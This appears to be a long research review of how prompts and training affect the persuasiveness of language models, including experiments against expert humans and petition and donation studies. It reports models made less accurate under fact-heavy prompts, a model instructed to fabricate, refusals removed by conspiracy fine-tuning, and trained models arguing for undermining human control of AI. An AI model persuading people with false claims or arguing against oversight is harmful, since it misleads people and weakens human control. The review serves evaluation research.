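Prompts were assigned to participants' models at random, so the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but the number of claims was never varied on its own. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make the model sound more confident, write more, or stay closer to the point, and any of these could help persuade. An experiment that held the argument fixed and varied only the number of supporting facts would separate these explanations. Until then, requests for evidence are a good place to start a prompt search, but the best prompt may not be the one that produces the most claims.

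### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt also made the models less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims in the experiments as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 also became less accurate, and more than half of Grok-3's claims under the information prompt failed the check.

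At these rates, the newer GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate and 10 or 11 inaccurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, compared with about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate under the others. The accurate share fell because the number of inaccurate claims rose about fivefold, while the number of accurate claims only somewhat more than doubled.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The fact-checker was a version of GPT-4o with web search, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the two professionals, but that comparison used messages from only one model, the August 2024 GPT-4o. Under the information prompt, the share of GPT-4.5's claims that were accurate also varied, from 56% in the second study to 72% in the third, only weeks later. The information prompt lowered accuracy in both studies, so that effect is more trustworthy than either percentage.

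Elsewhere in the experiments, persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that models become more persuasive by making things up. Anthropic's 2024 result had suggested that they do, since the prompt that permitted invention did best. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of participants a version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with explicit instructions to use fabricated information. This version was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than the one with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157). A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions and found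 no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once it took the total number of claims into account.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups of participants therefore heard almost equally accurate arguments. Telling this model to invent things didn't help it persuade people, but the test didn't measure what would happen if a model filled a conversation with well-chosen lies. The two results also may not conflict, because Anthropic's study used single written arguments, which give the reader no chance to question an invented fact.

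*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the experiments, offers a more innocent explanation for the loss of accuracy, which is that it may be a side effect of demanding many facts. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If this explanation is right, a search that rewards only persuasion would still tend to find prompts that lead to false claims, because its score doesn't penalize them. Evaluators have to record accuracy separately to know what kind of persuasion the search has found.

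### Prompting compared with the other levers

The same experiments varied several things besides the prompt. This table gives the average gain in persuasive effect from each.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 pp |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.32 pp |
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | +2.29 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 pp |
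| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Personalisation | +0.43 pp |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.26 pp (may be zero) |

The researchers measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its initial training. In the first study, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an effect of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points. At that rate, switching from the basic prompt to the information prompt had the same effect as using about 28 times as much computing power. The open-source models give a cleaner comparison because the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among them, each tenfold increase added 1.83 points, which lowers the figure to about 18 times.

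Both figures are rough conversions and may not apply to the most advanced models. Among models that different developers had post-trained using their own methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

Tailoring arguments to each person added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect with every method tested, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. One method added the participant's first rating of the issue, and their written reasons for it, to the prompt. This made no measurable difference in the first study's opening conversation and added 0.6 points in the next one. In other tests, the researchers trained a model or a reward model using details such as age, gender and political party.

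The small gains from personalisation suggest that a prompt that works well on average will work reasonably well for most people, at least among the kinds of participants and personal details tested here. That would make prompt search easier. If different people needed very different arguments, evaluators would have to search for the best prompt for each kind of person, with a separate sample for each.

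Supervised fine-tuning means training a model further on examples to imitate. The researchers chose 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study and trained the open-source models to copy them. The models' claims became 4.9 points more accurate, but the researchers detected no increase in persuasiveness. One possible reason is that a conversation can look successful because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying what was said to that person.

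The researchers built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, it chose among 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third. This worked well for open-source models but much less well for commercial ones, where it had no effect in the second study and added 0.80 percentage points in the third. The commercial models' replies may be more alike, which would give the reward model less to choose from.

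### What the 51% refers to

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. These numbers are easy to misread as a ranking of the two methods.

The 51% figure appears in the main text without a specific comparison, but it matches the detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B. This small model, which can run on a laptop, had an effect of 5.93 percentage points without the reward model and 8.97 with it, an increase of 51%. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The reward model increased the effect by about 32% for the two open-source models together and by about 6% for the commercial models.

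The 27%, by contrast, is the information prompt's average gain over the basic prompt across all the studies, so the abstract compares the best case for post-training with the average case for prompting. A fairer comparison would use the best case for both. In the third study, GPT-4.5 was 48% more persuasive under the information prompt than under the other prompts, close to the 51% for post-training. This comparison is still imperfect because its baseline is the average of seven prompts, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of post-training.

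Prompting also takes far less data and computation than using a reward model. Anyone can write a paragraph asking for facts and evidence, but building the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with real people, and using it means generating a dozen or more replies for every one the participant sees. Prompting therefore matters more for an evaluator worried about ordinary misuse, while the reward model matters more for groups with data and money, particularly if they want to use a small open model that no company controls.

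### The best combination, and what remained after a month

To estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable combination of conditions, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the choice of language model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. The average was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations, and rose to 26.1 pp among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

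To limit the exaggeration that comes from selecting the best performers, the researchers made each conversation's prediction with a statistical model fitted without that conversation. The estimate still has a sizeable margin of error. If people's adjusted ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for 500 conversations would be almost 2 pp either way.

For the strongest models in these experiments, choosing the right one of eight prompts produced nearly as large an effect as the full combination of methods. In the third study, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 pp, and the newer GPT-4o reached 15.4. Given the margins of error, neither figure is distinguishable from the full combination's 15.9. The GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o figures are averages that include conversations with and without the reward model and personalisation.

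Those effects come from ratings that people gave right after the conversation. In the first study, the researchers contacted participants again a month later. Among those who responded, the effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 pp, and the effect of the second from 9.0 to 3.8 pp. Some participants had read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message's effect was smaller at first but fell less, from 6.1 to 3.0 pp, so the conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared after a month.

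One prompt's advantage over another could also fade with time. The published persistence results pool the conversations with GPT-4o across all eight prompts. People may forget a long list of statistics sooner than a good story, in which case the information prompt's lead would shrink. Or its effect may last longer because the facts gave people a reason to change their minds. Ranking prompts by immediate ratings can't show which of these happens.

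### What eight prompts leave open

The researchers took eight prompts from theories of persuasion and compared them. They did not revise the best one or look for strategies that nobody had named. The result shows that the choice of prompt matters and that the information prompt was better than the other seven. It gives no reason to think that this prompt is close to the best possible.

Each strategy also had only one prompt. Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, which the researchers mention as a reason for testing several prompts. Some of the difference between storytelling and information may therefore come from how well those two prompts were written. Testing ten versions of each would have shown how much wording matters within a strategy, and whether the best storytelling prompt might beat an average information prompt, but it would have required many more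 participants.

Another limitation is that the reward model only compared candidate replies from the same prompt at each turn. It could choose the best information-style reply or the best storytelling reply, but it couldn't choose between them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that choosing across prompts would probably work better. A model could then open with a question, answer an objection with evidence, and tell a story when the evidence stopped working. The combined prompt allowed this switching, but it left the choice to a model that had no information about what had persuaded people before. A reward model trained on real conversations would have that information.

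Another limit is that the participants were paid volunteers who did not represent the UK population, although the main results on model scale hardly changed when the researchers weighted them by age, sex and education. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. The key results held when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds at all. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI.

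The survey setting may make the information prompt look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. The prompt works by giving a lot of facts to someone who keeps reading, and paid survey participants have good reason to keep reading. Hackenburg and colleagues note that outside an experiment, people may not choose to have a long and demanding political conversation with a chatbot. If most of them leave after one reply, the best prompt could be one that gets them to stay, and none of the eight prompts was written to do that.

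## Do these abilities come from the training text, and why would a model not show them by default?

The facts a model uses under the information prompt come from its training, but it could have learned how to persuade people from either the raw text or post-training. If it learned from persuasive writing in the raw text, a prompt only has to get it to imitate the right kind of writer. If the skill comes mostly from post-training, evaluators will find little in a model that never had the right post-training, however many prompts they try.

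### Many writers in one model

Reynolds and McDonell compare GPT-3 to a crowd of authors. One shortcut they suggest for choosing among them is to mention a well-known figure, such as Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose name implies a whole outlook. Such a prompt doesn't explain how to do the task. By the same reasoning, a prompt that casts a model as a trial lawyer doesn't have to teach it advocacy.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit this idea to earlier authors and apply it to modern assistants. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses raw text. Post-training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

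Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers can break a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features found before post-training usually still fit the model afterwards. One such feature, for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people to please them), is active on training text in which people flatter each other. When researchers artificially increased its activity, the Assistant became sycophantic too.

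*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly reports that the components that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer existed before post-training, and that post-training strengthened them. Across all these components, the effect grew by about a third. It more than doubled for the ten strongest, but picking the strongest ones exaggerates the growth.

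Neither work tested persuasion, and agreeing with a user is nearly the opposite of changing the user's mind. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

There is good reason to doubt that text alone makes a skilled persuader, because a book or web page records what somebody said to win an argument but rarely whether it worked. Post-training can supply that information, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a reward model that used ratings from real conversations. In their experiments, OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o also increased persuasiveness more than the best prompt did.

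### The default assistant tones persuasion down

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, tested how models rewrite persuasive text when the instructions don't mention persuasion. They collected short texts meant to influence people, such as clickbait, debate speeches and appeals for donations, and asked models to rewrite them. Three annotators judged whether each rewrite or its original used more persuasive language, and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Pauli and colleagues trained a scoring model on 2,697 of these pairs and used it to compare five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 200 new texts.

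All five models could make a text more or less persuasive on request. But when the system prompt only described a helpful assistant and the request was simply to paraphrase, they all tended to make the text less persuasive. Annotators who checked Llama 3's plain paraphrases also rated the originals more persuasive, by an average of 1.13 on a scale where 1 means marginally and 2 means moderately.

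The role assigned to Llama 3 affected how persuasive its writing was, even when it was asked only to paraphrase. As a journalist for a tabloid magazine, it typically made texts more persuasive than the originals, and much more persuasive than its paraphrases as a journalist for a scientific magazine. As a centre-right politician it still toned the texts down on average, but as a right-wing or extreme right-wing politician it did not. None of these prompts asked for persuasion or described a technique, so the model must already have associated a style with each role. This is probably the most direct evidence that a prompt can select a persuasive persona.

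However, this evidence is only about style. Pauli and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and tabloid prose may sound more persuasive while convincing fewer people. They also chose texts that were already persuasive, so a plain rewrite could reduce their persuasiveness more than it could increase it.

The models in that study are now old, and newer models have been given only part of its test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) repeated the rewriting task with 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but asked only for more persuasive versions.

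*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) comes closer to testing a plain paraphrase. It measured how well language models could detect persuasion before and after a text was paraphrased. Paraphrases by GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 lowered the detectors' scores by at most 3%. But a detector only classifies whether persuasion is present, so a text could lose much of its persuasive force and still be detected. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of roles on the leading models of 2026.

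### Able but unwilling

Dementaviciute and colleagues found another reason why a capable model may look unpersuasive. In one of their nine tests, they asked a model to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to factual questions. A second language model read each paragraph and then answered the question.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the reader model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Over all paragraphs, the models that declined most often tended to score lowest. An evaluator who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that some of the most capable models were among the weakest persuaders.

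The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasive ability, because the model may have argued mainly for the false claims that were easiest to defend, and its audience was a language model. Still, the overall score was low mostly because the model often declined to argue for the false claims. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this problem by testing a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do.

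### What further training adds

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to measure how much persuasive effect each stage of further training adds. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its maker had altered to refuse less, and trained it in three steps:

1. They trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories.
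2. They trained it on persuasive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, each paired with the claim it supports.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had moved readers more, a method called preference optimisation.

The conspiracy step was meant to make the model comply. The altered version still refused to make texts more persuasive, and the conspiracy pages stopped these refusals.

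The researchers recruited 835 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five groups. Everyone read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or expand the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after. The trained models and GPT-4 tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details. The control group read a single sentence stating the claim.

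| Source of the text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence (control) | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after step 1 | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama after step 2 | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama after step 3 | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change in agreement from 0.103 to 0.178 points (p = 0.006). These points are on the study's own scale, so they aren't comparable with effects in percentage points. After subtracting the control group's change, the effect was about 2.6 times as large as before training. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, perhaps because its pairs came from arguments the model had already been trained on. GPT-4 did no better than the single sentence, even though its prompt asked for persuasion.

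The gain from step 2 can't establish that training creates persuasive skill, because no group read texts from the model as it was before the conspiracy training. The model may have learned something new from the arguments, or they may have undone damage from the conspiracy pages.

The prompts may have differed too. To check that the models wrote coherent text, the researchers asked the conspiracy-trained model for informative answers and the two later models for more persuasive versions of a text. If they also used these prompts to generate the text for participants, part of the gain came from the difference in prompts.

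Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't register their analysis plan in advance, and some of their supplementary estimates don't match their averages. In one, GPT-4 is well ahead of the control group among people with a typical starting opinion, although the averages show no difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable gain when they trained open-source models to copy successful conversations. Their models were already attempting to persuade because every prompt told them to, but the conspiracy-trained Llama may not have been. If so, training on arguments may have changed what the Llama attempted more than it changed its ability to persuade.

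### Persuading without a request

In *Emergent Persuasion*, first released in December 2025, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to, and measured these attempts directly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 600 claims that ranged from plain facts to calls for violence. For each claim, the system prompt named the claim but didn't tell the model to argue for it, and a simulated user expressed doubt. A language model then judged whether the first reply tried to win the user over.

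The researchers first tried *steering*, which pushes a model's internal activity towards a trait while it writes, without changing the model itself. They steered the model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They also used a direction calculated from 36 pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair attempted persuasion and the other didn't. The rate of attempts rose slightly on some topics and fell on others, with no reliable increase.

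They then trained one version of the model further on malicious answers to ordinary questions, and another on 1,014 arguments about harmless topics. The arguments came from the same Anthropic study that Dalmiere and colleagues used, with the deliberately deceptive ones removed. The table shows how often each version tried to persuade the user to accept the claim.

| Kind of claim | Original model | Trained on malicious answers | Trained on harmless arguments |
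|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | 6% | 93% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 29% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 30% | 77% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The measure counts only arguments in favour of the claim, so a model that argues against a true statement scores nothing. This probably explains why the maliciously trained version fell from 91% to 6% on harmless facts.

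After training on harmless arguments, the model's attempts to promote conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. Arguments about harmless topics are unlikely to have taught it those theories, so it probably knew them already and became more willing to argue for them. The other increases on harmful topics are weaker evidence. The rise from 25% to 33% could be due to chance, and so could the rise on plainly harmful acts, which amounts to four replies if each kind of claim made up 100 of the 600.

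Chang and colleagues tested one small model and one set of arguments, and they measured whether the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. Within those limits, their results suggest that much of what a model needs to persuade comes from pre-training, while post-training strongly affects how readily the model uses it. An evaluator who had tried only steering, which failed, would have found the model hard to push into persuasion, even though about a thousand ordinary arguments were enough.

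### Eliciting knowledge and providing it

If a prompt can draw only on what a model knows, a prompt search should not help with questions that require knowledge the model lacks. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) tested this in *Beyond Elicitation*, using 15 sets of questions in medicine, law and finance. They ran several automatic prompt searches, including OPRO, on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The best search raised the average accuracy of the larger model, Llama 3.1, from 60.1% to 61.5%, and some searches lowered it.

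In their own method, a much larger model looks at the smaller model's mistakes, works out which facts it was missing, and adds them to the prompt. With these prompts, Llama's average accuracy reached 67.6%. On questions about medical codes, it rose from 28.3% to 51.7%.

So prompt search can supply knowledge a model lacks if someone puts it in the prompt. Xu and colleagues' claim is about prompts that contain instructions and few facts, and even for those prompts, one result doesn't fit. On the medical codes, a longer run of one ordinary search raised the other model, Qwen 2.5, from 35.0% to 50.0%, close to the 53.3% it reached with the added facts. That gain may be due to chance, since each task had only about 100 test questions.

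A lack of knowledge may also limit persuasion less than it limits exam performance, because an invented fact that would be marked wrong on an exam may still convince a participant. The information prompt, for example, made models more persuasive but less accurate. Missing knowledge may therefore limit the truthfulness of a model's arguments more than their persuasiveness. Current models also have far more knowledge than the small ones in this study, though they may still lack information about a local planning dispute or yesterday's news.

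If the winning prompt includes a file of statistics about the issue, the measured effect comes from the model and the file together. That result is useful if a political campaign could easily put together such a file, but reporting it as something the model could do alone would be misleading.

### Did the information prompt uncover an ability or teach one?

A prompt can provide a technique as well as facts. Suppose a prompt tells a model to ask about the listener's values, repeat them back, and only then make an argument. The model may be following a recipe that it would never have found for itself. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate this from an ability the model already had:

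- **Naming against explaining.** If a prompt that only names the technique works as well as one that explains it, the model already knew the technique.
- **Ordinary replies.** If the technique sometimes appears without the prompt, the prompt has made an existing habit more frequent.
- **An invented technique.** Researchers could describe a method that appears nowhere in the training text. A large gain from it would show that prompts can teach.
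- **The model before post-training.** If it can use the technique when continuing, say, a debate transcript, the ability came from pre-training.

On the available evidence, the information prompt seems to uncover an existing ability. The models had to find the facts, choose among them and fit them to the conversation themselves. In the third study of Hackenburg and colleagues, they made four or five factual claims per conversation even under the basic prompt, so the information prompt increased something they were already doing. It also helped GPT-4.5 more than the older GPT-4o, which fits the idea that it drew on abilities that differ between models, but a stronger model may also just follow instructions better. No published persuasion study seems to have tried an invented technique or compared naming a technique with explaining it.

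The prompt did provide the choice of strategy. The weaker results of the combined prompt showed that the models didn't reliably choose the best one on their own.

The right figure for an evaluator to use therefore depends on who chooses the strategy. Someone who wants to misuse a model can copy the information prompt without knowing why it works, so the effect of that prompt is the relevant figure. If the model has to choose its own strategy, the smaller effects of the basic and combined prompts are better guides.

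## Does a prompt that works in one study work with other models, people and settings?

The evidence that the information prompt beats seven others comes from British adults who talked with models released by early 2025 and rated their agreement minutes later. Someone who wants to misuse a model may use a newer one on a different audience. A prompt reliably brings out persuasive ability only if its effect transfers to new models, audiences and settings. If the information prompt loses its lead whenever one of these changes, evaluators have to search again each time.

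In a weak sense, a prompt transfers if it still changes minds in the new setting, compared with a control conversation. But a capable model might manage that under almost any instruction to persuade, so this says little about the prompt. It is more informative to ask whether the prompt keeps its gain over the basic prompt:

gain(s) = E(information prompt, s) − E(basic prompt, s)

Here s is the setting (the model, participants, issues, outcome and form of the conversation), and E is the persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments the gain was 2.29 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to skip new searches needs the gain to be positive and the prompt to stay at or near the top of the ranking. The prompt could fall in the ranking despite a positive gain, because another prompt could benefit more from the change of setting.

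Checking whether the gain holds in one new setting takes much less work than a new search. About 1,200 conversations with each of the two prompts would be enough, according to the earlier calculation.

### The same prompt against expert humans

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the comparison of AI with human persuaders used as an example at the start. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released it in June 2026 and revised it in November. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, the AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six used the information strategy that had been most persuasive in the 2025 experiments. The researchers did not tell participants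 whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours each researching them, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. The canvassers in the third experiment worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

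In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again. Their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. AI's lead over them was 4.1 pp, compared with 6.0 pp before coaching. (That 6.0 is higher than the table's 4.6 because it uses AI's effect in the first experiment alone, whereas the table pools three experiments.)

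In the same experiment, the researchers also restricted one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. The ordinary AI sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these restrictions, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the ordinary version, a loss of about 30%.

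Short, slow messages removed almost a third of the effect, even though the strategy and the kind of participant stayed the same. An evaluator who tests a prompt in a chat window with no length limit may therefore overestimate how well it would work in text messages or social media replies. The experiment changed message length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every breakdown of the results. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average, and the highest, 9.9 pp for a coached debater, was 4 pp below it. AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp, and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Its lead was 8.7 pp among people initially fairly opposed to the stance (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 pp among those fairly favourable to it (at the 75th). The lead was also somewhat larger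 among people who knew less about the issue.

### What the lead says about the prompt

These results establish transfer in the weak sense. Using the information strategy, six models persuaded people better than skilled humans did, and most of these models were newer than those in the 2025 experiments. This is useful to an evaluator because a strategy published in 2025 was enough to reach expert level with later models, without a new search.

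But the experiments never compared prompts for changing opinions, so they can't separate how much of AI's lead over a debater came from this particular instruction and how much the model would have achieved with any persuasive instruction. The information strategy could have added nothing over the basic prompt, or it could have added 5 percentage points, as it did for GPT-4.5. The consistent lead across issues and subgroups therefore doesn't show that the prompt's gain was consistent. The experiments also don't rule out a better prompt for these models.

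The researchers wanted to compare AI with people, so it made sense to use the best prompt they knew. They also had enough conversations to test that prompt's gain over the basic one. The first two experiments included 6,489 conversations with the ordinary AI. If half of those had used the basic prompt, the researchers could have detected a difference of about 1.4 pp, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

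The human debaters also picked the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group argued for the same ones, so the ten issues are not a representative sample of topics. Letting the debaters choose gave them their best chance, but it may have made the effects larger than they would be on issues picked at random.

Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason to expect the strategy to work elsewhere. Facts seem to drive persuasion by both humans and AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could not detect a difference between AI and humans. If facts do drive persuasion, the information prompt should help wherever a model has room to make many claims.

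The results for the slowed AI support this account less well than the overall figure suggests. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. The coached debaters made fewer than five, judging by the reported increase, but were just as persuasive. So making more than twice as many claims brought no visible advantage at the same length and pace. The debaters may have chosen better claims or answered objections better, or perhaps persuasion depends on how much people read.

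Accuracy seems to matter little to this kind of persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change, and participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). So a prompt that pushes a model to make more claims than it has good evidence for may still work on a new audience, because they won't notice the unsupported claims.

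### From opinions to signatures and donations

The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to testing the gain from the prompt. This is the study, described earlier, in which different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. It involved 14,779 British participants and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

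The first of the paper's two experiments compared the information prompt with 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts across five models. The information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard units, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. So it kept its advantage in changing opinions when the models and topics changed. The size of this advantage is harder to interpret, because some of the random prompts may have been worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive.

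The information prompt's advantage disappeared for signatures. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points, while the random prompts raised it by about 13. In the second experiment, the information prompt came last for signing and a combined prompt came first, the reverse of their order in 2025. The choice of prompt also mattered less for signatures than for opinions. The best of the eight strategies had about one and a half times the effect of the worst on signatures, but more than ten times on opinions.

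The researchers report no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The estimated correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are very imprecise because they use so few data points. A standard calculation gives a range of about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the two outcomes could still be fairly closely related. The information prompt's last-place result is better evidence because it comes from an experiment that randomly assigned thousands of people.

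The strategies changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but produced signatures mostly among people who did. A campaign that wants its supporters to act therefore needs to run its prompt search with different participants and a different outcome measure from a campaign that wants to convert opponents.

The researchers therefore replaced the ordinary information prompt in the fourth experiment against expert humans, which measured donations. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, a strategy that had worked for petitions. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

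AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The petition strategy evidently transferred in the weak sense that it also raised donations, but nobody tested whether it beat other prompts there. The stakes were also small, since each percentage point was worth one penny.

Researchers have tested transfer between audiences less than transfer between outcomes. Participants in the 2025 experiments, the petition study and the comparison with experts were all adults in Britain recruited through the same website. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries and between subject areas, but their experiments were about manipulation. A study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland gives some support for the information strategy outside Britain. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good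 persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes how participants talked with an AI that favoured one of the leading candidates. Relevant facts and evidence again seemed to persuade them.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Studies of older models found much weaker results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. On average, the models were about as persuasive as the humans. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.6 of a point.

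The studies behind this average had very different results. About 76% of the variation between their estimates could not be explained by sampling error. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the subject or the format (a single message or a conversation) accounted for the differences. No single factor did, but together the three explained 82% of the variation between studies. Conversations favoured the models much more than single messages did.

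That 82% deserves little weight. The statistical model estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitting. It also found that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models once format and subject were held constant, which is hard to believe. This is probably because every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversations, so the data can barely separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the format.

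They did not record the prompts each study used, which is the more serious gap for prompt transfer. Some of the variation they attribute to models and formats could come from how well each team prompted its model. Two teams testing the same model on the same topic could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether it beats humans if one wrote a poor prompt.

The meta-analysis doesn't contradict the later results. Its search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covers is Claude 3.7. The experiments against experts used later models, long conversations, and a strategy chosen because it had performed best in a large comparison. Any of these differences could explain the change from a tie to a clear lead, but no study has varied them one at a time.

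Even the advantage of conversation may depend on the setting. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which long exchanges and highly customised messages did no better than one basic argument.

### Outside paid experiments

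All of these studies paid people to take part. In the November essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI out-persuades experts in experiments but argues that this does not carry over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. He reasons that their influence should be visible by now if they were as powerful as the experiments suggest, and he finds no evidence of it. He attributes this to models being unable to make people listen, even though they may win arguments.

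Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, made a similar case in September. He thinks persuasion is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The UK AI Security Institute also reports little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change.

One study estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the same research found traditional methods can currently reach more people.

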